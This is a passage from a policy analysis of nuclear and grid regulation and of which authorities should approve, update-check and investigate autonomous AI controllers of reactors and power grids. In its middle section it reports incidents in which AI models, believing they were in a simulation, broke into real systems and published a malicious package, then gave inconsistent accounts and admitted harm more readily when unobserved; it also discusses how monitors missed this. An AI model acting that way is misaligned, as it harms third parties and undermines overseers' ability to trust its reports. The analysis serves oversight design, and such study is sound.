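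One of the review's cases concerns a closed reactor at Winfrith in southern England. Workers had to remove asbestos before they could dismantle the reactor core, and high radiation and the layout of the site made this difficult. A licensed contractor did the work under a plan prepared with the nuclear regulator and asbestos experts from the workplace regulator. After four years, the approved plan was withdrawn because of a change in regulators. The company in charge of the site then had to get its own asbestos licence, even though the contractor already had one.

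According to the Fingleton review, the second licence duplicated records and did not change how anyone did the work. It delayed the project by 12 months at a cost of about £4 million, and postponing the next phase added another £4.5 million. If that account is complete, the licence was pure duplication and left the hazard in the building for an extra year. But the review does not give the regulator's reasons for wanting the licence. It also does not directly reference the evidence behind its case studies, partly so that people would speak openly, so an outsider cannot check whether the regulator had found a real weakness in the old plan.

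The review's example of successful coordination is Sellafield, a large nuclear site in north-west England with old ponds and silos of radioactive waste. Since 2014, senior people from six organisations, including the nuclear and environmental regulators, the site's owner and its operator, have met every three months to remove obstacles to the clean-up. The group has helped to remove old fuel from one of the ponds. Fingleton presents this as evidence for having a lead regulator, but it better supports holding regular meetings between decision-makers, since the group brought the organisations together without merging them. Similar groups have worked less well at other sites, perhaps because the danger there seemed less urgent.

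In another of the review's examples, a company decided against a modular manufacturing method that could have saved substantial time and money, partly because it thought the regulator would object. The regulator said nobody had asked. An early conversation might have solved this problem, but merging agencies would not have, because the problem had little to do with the number of regulators.

#### The lead regulator and the commission

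As a quick remedy, Fingleton proposed making the nuclear regulator, ONR, the default lead whenever a significant project has several regulators. A slower remedy was to create a five-member Commission for Nuclear Regulation, which would need a new law. The commission would have the final say on major decisions and could settle disputes between regulators about safety, the environment or planning. ONR would still handle daily enforcement at existing plants.

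This model deals well with conflict, because a company facing incompatible demands would have somewhere to take them. It is less clearly an improvement for finding hazards. If the commission overrules an environmental regulator that has spotted a real problem, the second check achieves nothing. The review proposed staff to challenge overly conservative decisions but nobody equivalent to challenge decisions that are not cautious enough, even though it would make protecting health and safety the commission's primary duty.

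The review also aimed for one regulator per type of hazard where possible. It considered moving control of radioactive substances from the Environment Agency to ONR, but heard that this overlap caused fewer problems and that the move would disrupt the agency. It instead recommended giving ONR the same powers as the agency, so that the two could agree which of them leads at each site. This increases the overlap in their formal powers, and it will reduce duplication only if the two regulators keep to their agreements.

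#### What the government has done

The UK government accepted all 47 of the review's recommendations in March 2026. In *Building our nuclear nation* (2026), it promised to merge the defence nuclear regulator into ONR, create the commission and finish the reforms by the end of 2027 if Parliament has time. It said that better coordination, repeated designs and more proportionate permits could avoid months of delay and hundreds of millions of pounds in extra costs at two large new plants. These forecasts cover several changes together, so even if the savings appear, it will be hard to tell how much came from having a lead regulator.

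The lead-regulator arrangement is already in place, but its benefits are still being demonstrated. ONR set up a group of six regulators in early 2026, and wrote in Innovation News Network's *Reforming nuclear regulation* (2026) that it was now focused on "demonstrating the practical benefits" on real projects. The Environment Agency has also reorganised its nuclear work under one leader, according to World Nuclear News' *UK nuclear regulators set out plans to implement reforms* (2026), and warned that having enough nuclear experts would be critical. A regulator that lacks experts may struggle to contribute to a joint decision, even if the process is well coordinated.

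Progress on the rest has been slow. Wangmo (2026), in *Government ‘slow walking’ on delivering nuclear regulatory overhaul*, reported that the Centre for British Progress had found significant headway on only 10 of the 47 recommendations. Under a new ONR policy, inspectors may consider good practice from outside the nuclear industry. This change could help with AI in particular, because inspectors have few established benchmarks for it within the industry.

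The academics Andy Stirling and Phil Johnstone argue in Policy Brief's *UK Civil-Military Nuclear Policy* (2026) that the reforms rest on assumption rather than evidence and that the government plays down the safety risks. They also object that ministers never compared nuclear power with cheaper and faster alternatives. This objection is mainly about energy policy, and Fingleton's task was to improve nuclear regulation, not to decide whether Britain needs reactors. Their criticism of the evidence is stronger, because Fingleton's review documents delays in some detail but does not measure how often a second regulator prevented harm.

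*A “Radical Reset” or Regulatory Recalibration* (2026), by lawyers at 39 Essex Chambers, raises a different concern, that the changes might reduce regulatory independence. The government plans to let ONR consider economic growth, climate and national security in carrying out its functions. A lead regulator with those goals could coordinate decisions faster but make worse decisions about safety.

### Comparing regulators over the same hazard

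The evidence that inconsistent rules cost companies money is fairly strong, since it comes from a large study, government counts and individual projects. The evidence about safety is much weaker, because almost nobody has compared what happens when one regulator examines a piece of equipment with what happens when two do.

Research on bank supervision shows that a better comparison is possible. *Inconsistent Regulators* (Agarwal, Lucca, Seru and Trebbi, 2014) compared federal and state supervisors that take turns examining the same US banks. Both use the same rating scale, and a fixed schedule determines whose turn it is, so neither supervisor could distort the comparison by choosing the weaker banks.

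Federal supervisors lowered a bank's rating almost twice as often as state supervisors did. Banks also failed more often where state supervisors were more lenient than federal ones. This suggests that a second supervisor can correct the first one's leniency. It also complicates the lesson from Kalmenovitz and colleagues, because inconsistent judgements can impose costs on a company and still protect the public, so removing the inconsistency helps only if the better judgement is kept.

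The same method would be hard to use for nuclear plants or aircraft, because serious accidents are so rare. Suppose 100 plants under one regulator each average one serious accident per 1,000 years of operation, and 100 plants under two regulators average half that rate. Over 30 years, researchers would expect three accidents in the first group and one or two in the second. Chance could easily produce that difference, or reverse it. Researchers would have to rely on more frequent events, such as emergency shutdowns or faults that inspectors find before start-up. These are useful, but a regulator that inspects more closely will find more faults, so a safer plant can have a worse record.

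Work on AI regulators has not filled this gap. From April 2024, four British regulators ran a year-long pilot in which companies could get one joint answer to a question about AI or digital products. The regulators cover competition, finance, data protection and communications, and none of them licenses reactors or certifies trains. Such a service can show whether companies get answers faster, but not whether the answers prevent accidents. In the US, GAO reported in September 2025 that it had identified 94 government-wide requirements related to AI. Most concern how federal agencies use and manage AI themselves, so the count provides little information about how safety regulators coordinate.

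Regulators could run a more informative test without waiting for an accident. Engineers could hide known faults in a simulated control system, and a sector regulator and an AI authority could then examine it separately. Comparing their results would show how many faults each found, how many both missed and how much work they duplicated. The two teams could then examine another system together, to see whether sharing information helped them find more faults or only led them to make the same mistakes. ONR's sandboxes already bring several regulators together to study mock safety cases, so much of the organisation needed for this test is already in place.

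## What the cases imply for autonomous control systems

An autonomous control system chooses and carries out actions without a person approving each one. The table compares the seven cases that bear on who should oversee such systems.

| Case | How authority is divided | Gap | Duplication | Where the expertise lies | Strength of the evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI in EU nuclear plants | Draft guidelines leave reactor AI to nuclear regulators | AI that operators rank as unimportant, such as maintenance tools | Little for reactor controls | Nuclear regulators know reactors but have few AI specialists | Weak: legal texts and mock safety cases |
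| EU electricity control rooms | The AI Act and grid rules both apply | Software sold as an optimiser, and operators that are not critical entities | Little so far, because the AI duties start in December 2027 | Grid companies know the grid, and vendors assess their own AI | Weak: draft guidelines and no enforcement |
| EU aircraft, trains, vehicles and machinery | Sector law absorbs the AI requirements | The years before sector rules on AI exist | Machinery law and the AI Act, until legislators moved machinery | Strongest in aviation, but partly dependent on industry | Strong on the 737 MAX, weak on the AI rules |
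| South Korea and Montana | A general law names infrastructure and accepts compliance with some other laws | In Montana, no official reads the risk policy | In South Korea, possibly AI law and nuclear law | Mostly sector regulators | Weak: new laws and almost no enforcement |
| Cybersecurity at US nuclear plants | Two regulators negotiated a boundary | Turbine controls and similar equipment, from 2008 | Two sets of security rules, at a cost nobody measured | NRC for plants, NERC for the grid | Strong on authority, weak on attacks prevented |
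| US workplace safety and clean air | The general law gives way when a sector regulator acts, or when EPA finds its protection adequate | Cabin crew, for nearly 39 years | Radiation limits at hospitals and laboratories, for about four years | Divided by type of hazard | Strong: court records, audits and EPA's survey |
| Driverless taxis in California | Federal and state regulators keep separate powers | A whole fleet's behaviour in a power cut | Separate briefings about one crash | Several agencies know vehicles, but none studied the fleet and the city together | Strong on two incidents, weak on how common they are |

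In most of these cases, a regulator already had authority over the hazard but did not examine it, as with cabin crew, the late change to the 737 MAX and the taxi fleet in the power cut. A lack of authority was the main problem only in the turbine control and Montana cases. A second regulator therefore helps only if it examines the hazard itself.

Duplication ended sooner than gaps did, probably because companies complained about duplication. But the cases are not a random sample, since each reached a court, a legislature or the news because people disagreed or something went wrong. The table therefore provides little evidence about arrangements that worked without trouble.

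In most of the older cases the equipment changed slowly, whereas a supplier can change a learned controller overnight. The California case deserves the most weight here because it is the only one that involves an autonomous system in wide public use. It applies less directly to power grids, because a grid cannot simply stop, as a taxi can, when its software fails to interpret a situation.

### AI control of reactors and grids so far

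In July 2026 researchers reported that AI had adjusted a reactor's power from more than a thousand miles away. Idaho National Laboratory's *Researchers achieve remote, autonomous power control of a research reactor* (2026) describes how computers in Idaho calculated movements for an auxiliary control rod in PUR-1, a low-power research reactor at Purdue University in Indiana. The team first used an ordinary automatic control loop, then added a reinforcement learning model. The system corrected small power fluctuations, and nobody on site moved the rod by hand.

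The AI acted without approval for each movement, but only within a narrow task, and the reactor's own safety controls could always override it. It probably belongs in region two of the three-country nuclear paper, where the AI decides but a failure matters little. The team also relied on a "digital twin", a detailed computer model that predicts how the reactor will behave (Nuclear News, *Researchers demonstrate remote real-time adjustment of PUR-1 reactor*, 2026). Holding a small reactor steady is much easier than following a city's demand for electricity.

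Researchers have mostly studied that harder job in simulation. Michigan Engineering's *Reinforcement learning for nuclear microreactor control* (2025) describes several learning agents that together adjusted the output of a simulated Holos-Quad, a design for a very small reactor. The ACORN project goes further, with AI models that update themselves while running to compensate for failed or worn equipment. Idaho National Laboratory's March 2026 slides on the project still listed asking regulators for their views among the tasks for bringing it to market.

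The most ambitious plan is PROMETHEUS, a demonstration reactor. The laboratory's director told Congress in January that AI systems would design, manufacture and operate it "with minimal human intervention", according to Power Magazine.

Grid companies have been more cautious with AI in their control rooms. In July 2025, for example, California's grid operator announced a pilot of Genie, a generative AI tool that analyses reports of planned equipment outages for the operator's staff, who then make the decisions themselves.

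### Approving the system

A sector regulator is better placed to approve a controller's first use, because the danger depends on the equipment. An error in control rod position that barely matters at PUR-1 could push the fuel in a commercial reactor past its operating limits. The nuclear regulator knows those limits and can keep the reactor shut down if the evidence that the controller is safe is poor.

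An AI authority would have wider experience of learned models than many sector regulators. That is a good reason to lend specialists to the sector regulator, but a weak reason to transfer the decision to the AI authority.

This answer works less well for grids, where the energy regulator often has the knowledge but no procedure for approving systems. Lawmakers could extend North America's advance review of automatic protection schemes to software that chooses its own response. That would bring an AI dispatcher under review without creating a new agency.

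### Approving later updates

Updates are harder, because both the AI Act and nuclear law let companies decide which changes need a new review. The Act, as quoted by Osborne Clarke, defines a "substantial modification" as a change that the provider did not plan for in its original assessment and that affects compliance or gives the system a new purpose. A vendor can therefore describe future retraining in its original assessment and avoid repeating the assessment after each update. This is sensible for small corrections, but it lets a vendor of infrastructure software both write the plan and judge whether its updates followed it.

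US reactor operators screen their own changes too. They need the NRC's approval if, for example, a change would increase the likelihood of an accident more than minimally. An engineer can usually estimate that increase for a change to a pump, but when a model is retrained, the operator may not know the increase until after extensive testing. The number of altered lines of code is almost no guide to it.

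Reviewing every update in full would not work either. If a supplier released a new version each month and a review took three months, a year's updates would require three years of review work. The sector regulator would do better to approve a fixed version, a set of tests and firm limits on what the controller may do. The plant could then install updates that passed the tests, but any that failed or needed wider limits would require a full review.

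The sector regulator should make that decision, but an AI authority is better placed to write some of the tests and keep them secret. If a supplier knows every test in advance, it can tune the model to pass without making it safer in other situations. An AI authority could hold back some tests and use them across several industries. ACORN would need different treatment because it learns while running, so there is no separate update to test. The regulator would have to approve limits on its learning or, as EASA proposes for aircraft, refuse such systems for now.

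### Examining a general-purpose model bought from another company

A general authority is better placed than a sector regulator to oversee the model itself, because the same model may run in a reactor controller, a grid dispatcher and a hospital's scheduling software, and its maker holds most of the evidence about how it behaves.

#### A failure that a component test could miss

In September 2026 Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, assessed four incidents in which its models broke into real computer systems during hacking exercises. The models were told they were in a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration error had left them connected. Anthropic found two recurring faults: the models disregarded or misread evidence that they were on the real internet, and they were willing to cause harm to complete a narrow task.

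In the most serious incident, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded a malicious package to a public software repository, and 15 systems installed it. Researchers later reran the model from midway points in the task and gave it clearer signs that its surroundings were real. It acknowledged possible harm more often, but its actions hardly changed until the evidence was unambiguous. Separate copies of the model, shown each piece of evidence without the task history, were much more likely to recognise a real system.

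An engineer running a safety test with one reading at a time would therefore have seen better judgement than the model showed over a task lasting many hours. Anthropic's own pre-release tests did not reveal a problem this severe. One type of monitor would also have missed the Mythos 5 incident, because the model's written reasoning led it to classify the environment as simulated. Anthropic's newer monitors, which can block actions as they happen, reliably caught such behaviour.

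A reactor controller could plausibly have a similar fault. Its developers would have to train and test it mainly on simulated emergencies, so a real emergency would look a lot like another simulation. A controller that mistook it for a simulation might keep pursuing its output target when it should hand over to the operators.

The incidents are only indirect evidence about autonomous control systems. Anthropic had instructed the models to attack computers and had removed its products' usual safeguards, and it thinks such behaviour is unlikely in ordinary use. It is also assessing its own products, although the findings are unflattering and METR, an independent evaluator, has agreed to investigate. The incidents show that this kind of failure exists in capable models and that testing can miss it, but they cannot be used to estimate how often a reactor controller would fail in this way.

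An independent reactor trip would catch a temperature that is too high, but not a long series of individually acceptable commands that wears out equipment or leaves a grid with too little spare capacity.

#### What the AI Office can do

The European Commission's AI Office supervises general-purpose models throughout the EU. Since 2 August 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert, it has also had exclusive competence over certain AI systems built on them. The model and the system must come from the same company or corporate group. Under the amended Act, the AI Office can:

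- demand documents and training data, and source code if the other evidence proves insufficient;
- order a company to provide access to its system and explain it;
- inspect premises and appoint outside experts;
- fine the company, or take the system off the market.

The AI Office's exclusive competence does not extend to AI in Annex I products or to the infrastructure systems in Annex III. The European Parliament and Council say that national authorities should remain responsible where a sector has specific supervision. So if an AI company built a grid dispatcher on its own model, the AI Office would supervise the model and a national authority would supervise the dispatcher. This keeps grid expertise in the supervision of the dispatcher, but it divides oversight of a fault like the one Anthropic found, which appears in the model and causes damage through the system.

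The EU AI Act provides one link between national authorities and the AI Office. If a national authority cannot finish investigating a high-risk system because it lacks information about the model, it can ask the AI Office for help, but only after making every appropriate effort to get the information itself. The Office must supply what it considers relevant within 30 days. The authority can also call on the EU's scientific panel of independent AI experts, though its government may have to pay their fees.

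Some regulators with the most dangerous equipment probably cannot use this link, because it is open only to market surveillance authorities investigating high-risk systems under the Act. A nuclear regulator examining reactor cooling would meet neither condition if the Commission's draft exclusion stands, and EASA works under aviation law. Legislators could fix this with a small amendment that lets any safety regulator make the same request.

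Another rule may unintentionally discourage cooperation. The European Commission's draft guidelines would treat a general-purpose AI system as high-risk if its provider presents it as suitable for almost anything and does not consistently exclude high-risk uses. Excluding them only in the terms of service would not be enough. An AI company could respond by clearly excluding infrastructure in all its materials, which would also free it from the duty to help a utility that used the system anyway.

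### Examining effects across sectors

Neither kind of authority does this task well today. Suppose 100 sites, including small reactors, battery operators and data centres, use controllers built on the same model. A misleading price forecast leads each site to change its output or demand by 30 megawatts within the same few minutes. Each change is unremarkable alone, but together they total 3,000 megawatts, the largest sudden loss that continental Europe's fast reserves are meant to cover.

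The grid operator is best placed to calculate what would happen if an AI model used at several sites failed, because it already simulates the loss of large power plants. But it treats most failures at separate sites as unrelated, and it may not know that the sites share a model. An AI authority could tell it, but would need a register of which models control which equipment, and the EU does not have one. Providers register infrastructure AI nationally, outside the main EU database, so a weakness shared by systems in five countries could be hard to detect from any one of them.

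The AI Act requires providers of high-risk systems to analyse, "where relevant", how their products interact with other AI systems. A vendor can study how its own controller reacts to a price forecast, but it has no right to inspect a competitor's controller. It makes sense for the AI authority to identify the shared models and for the grid operator to simulate them failing together. Giving one agency both responsibilities would not guarantee that anyone examined the combined risk, as San Francisco's power cut showed.

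### Investigating incidents

A sector regulator or an independent accident investigator should lead the investigation, because someone has to secure the site and reconstruct what the equipment did. AI specialists have to work out what the model did, and the Anthropic incidents show how easily a quick answer can mislead.

After an accident, investigators cannot rely only on an AI controller's own account of what it did. Anthropic first reported in July that Claude had treated real systems as part of the exercise. Two months later, it concluded that the models' reasoning had been biased towards believing this despite considerable evidence against it. The company regretted making strong claims about a model's beliefs based on what the model had said. Mythos 5 also answered later questions inconsistently, and it more readily admitted possible harm when told that outsiders would not see the reply.

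Investigators can learn more by rerunning the model with altered evidence, but this requires the exact version, the full record of inputs and specialist staff. Few railway or nuclear investigators have all three. The AI Act helps preserve the evidence by requiring providers to tell the authorities before altering a high-risk system in a way that could affect an investigation. Giving outsiders access can also help uncover missed incidents. Anthropic's first search, of about 141,000 transcripts, missed the fourth incident, which staff found only while assembling records for METR.

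Incident reporting is the weak point. A provider of a high-risk system normally has up to 15 days to report a serious incident, but only two if the incident seriously and irreversibly disrupts critical infrastructure. National authorities must then notify the Commission. But if other EU law already imposes equivalent reporting duties on an Annex III provider, the Act requires it to report only breaches of fundamental rights to the AI authority. That provider would report an AI-caused blackout only under the other law. This avoids duplicate reports but, as with reactors, other industries may learn of the failure only if the authorities share the report.

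### A general-purpose model that adjusts a small reactor

Suppose a utility runs a 50-megawatt reactor near a town. A vendor sells the utility a controller built on another company's general-purpose AI model. Every five minutes, the controller reads the state of the plant, demand forecasts and messages from the grid company, then sends a new output target to the conventional equipment that moves the control rods and turbine valves. A separate protection system can shut the reactor down.

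One night a faulty data feed shows demand swinging up and down. The model, which was trained mostly in a simulator, treats the strange numbers as a test and keeps following them. Every command is within the approved limits. By morning, dozens of power changes have worn out a valve. It sticks, and the reactor shuts down just as demand peaks.

The table marks who, other than the vendor, would have examined each step.

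| Step | EU | South Korea | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effect on the reactor, before use | Once, by the nuclear regulator | Once, by the nuclear regulator, though the vendor may have to write its risk file twice | Once, by the NRC |
| Effect on the grid, before use | Once, by the grid company | Once, by the grid operator | Once, by the grid company, which agrees limits with the plant |
| Security of the remote data link | Possibly **twice**, under nuclear and general cybersecurity law | Possibly **twice**, for the same reason | Possibly **twice**, by the NRC at the plant and NERC at a distant control centre |
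| How the bought-in model behaves in this job | **Not at all**, unless the nuclear regulator insists | **Not at all**, unless the nuclear regulator insists | **Not at all**, unless the NRC insists |
| An update to the model | Once if the operator treats it as a safety change, otherwise **not at all** | The same | The same |
| The same model failing at many sites | **Not at all** | **Not at all** | **Not at all** |
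| The shutdown, afterwards | Once, or **twice** if the AI Act's high-risk duties apply | Once, and possibly **twice** after the AI law's grace period | Possibly **twice**, by the NRC and NERC |

The three legal systems require different paperwork but have the same gaps. All three send inspectors to the reactor, but none clearly requires anyone to check whether the AI model can tell a broken data feed from a test.

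#### The EU

The nuclear regulator would review the controller's effect on the reactor. The AI Act's high-risk duties could apply only through the electrical side of the plant, and only if a member state had designated the utility as a critical entity. The controller's vendor, like the AI dispatcher's, could argue that its product is only an optimiser.

If one company made both the model and the reactor controller, the rules, read literally, could make the AI Office the controller's only supervisor under the AI Act. National authorities keep control of AI systems in the Annex III infrastructure category, but the Commission's draft puts reactor AI outside that category. The AI Office would have very little to supervise, because no high-risk duties would apply.

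#### South Korea

The AI Basic Act would cover the whole controller if a failure could significantly affect people's safety. Unless the decree accepts nuclear law as equivalent, the vendor would describe many hazards twice, once in its AI risk plan and once for the nuclear regulator.

The Act has separate safety duties for AI trained with at least 10²⁶ computing operations. These duties could apply to the company that made the general-purpose model. But they concern risks across the model's life and would not require anyone to test it on faulty data from a reactor.

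#### The United States

The NRC would have sole authority over the controller's effect on reactor safety, and states could not add their own rules. The agency proposed Part 53, its rules for advanced reactors, in 2024 and has since finished it. The NRC says the final rule covers subjects including staffing, cybersecurity and quality assurance. Counsel Stack's contents list for the rule includes sections on the role of personnel in safe operation and on "self-reliant-mitigation facilities", the rule's term for plants that can handle accidents without human action.

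The 2024 proposal would have allowed reactors to follow outside signals if a protection system, an automated control or an operator could immediately refuse a demand that threatened safety. That is a good rule for a single dangerous command. In this example, the protection system would not have refused any command, because each one was safe and only the pattern over the whole night was harmful.

NERC's standard on coordination between nuclear plants and grid companies could help if the two sides agreed to limit the number of power changes per day. They would probably think of this only if someone had already studied how the controller fails. NERC's standards would not apply to many smaller reactors, since they generally cover single generators above about 20 megawatts.

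### Three ways to combine the authorities

#### A lead sector regulator with AI specialists on call

Under this arrangement, the nuclear or energy regulator makes every decision and borrows AI experts when it needs them. Germany's coordination centre and the EU's scientific panel already work roughly this way. One agency remains clearly responsible, and a country does not need a full AI team at each regulator.

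Its main weakness, as with the 737 MAX, is that an agency has to recognise a problem before it asks for help. A regulator that saw our small reactor's controller as ordinary scheduling software would never ask. Lawmakers could reduce this risk by making consultation compulsory in certain cases, such as whenever a general-purpose model sends commands to equipment or a controller keeps learning while in use. They could also require the regulator to respond to the specialists' advice in writing, so that there would be a record if it ignored the advice.

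#### Joint approval

Under this arrangement, the plant needs approval from both authorities, so each must conduct a review. This suits a first approval, when the utility can wait and the two authorities can study the simulator, the data and the reactor together.

Joint approval by two authorities is poorly suited to updates. If each authority wrongly sent back 20% of sound updates, for unrelated reasons, joint approval would delay 36% of them (1 − 0.8 × 0.8), including corrections to known faults. In Anthropic's simulated version of the Mythos 5 incident, that model took a severely harmful action about 80% of the time, compared with roughly 30% for two newer models. A plant that had to keep an old version while two agencies reviewed its replacement could therefore be running the more dangerous one. Each agency might also leave the difficult part of the review to the other, as in Michael Ting's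 model.

#### A general authority with a veto

The sector regulator could instead approve the system alone, with an AI authority able to block the approval. This would protect against a sector regulator that is too close to its industry or lacks the expertise to judge the system, and most applications would need only one decision.

But the AI authority would be deciding without knowing what would happen if it vetoed a system. A controller with a small chance of failure might replace tired operators or older equipment that are more likely to fail, and only the sector regulator could make that comparison. The AI authority would also have an incentive to veto too often, since the public would blame it for accidents it had allowed but would rarely hear about accidents it had caused by blocking a safer system. Alternatively, an authority that recognized its ignorance might never use the veto.

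An AI authority's veto over model versions would be easier to defend than a veto over plants. If the authority found that a model mistook real emergencies for tests, it could bar that version from safety-related control in every industry until the maker fixed it. This decision depends mostly on knowledge of the model, and the Commission can already restrict or recall a general-purpose model under the AI Act. Sector regulators would need some warning and a say in the timing, because removing a controller from a running power plant can itself be dangerous.

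For a single plant, a lead regulator with compulsory specialist advice looks the most workable of the three options. It gives the decision to the people who can stop the equipment, and lawmakers can partly correct its main weakness. But if one model failed at many sites, the shared failure might go uninvestigated unless the specialists could also open an inquiry without a sector regulator's request.
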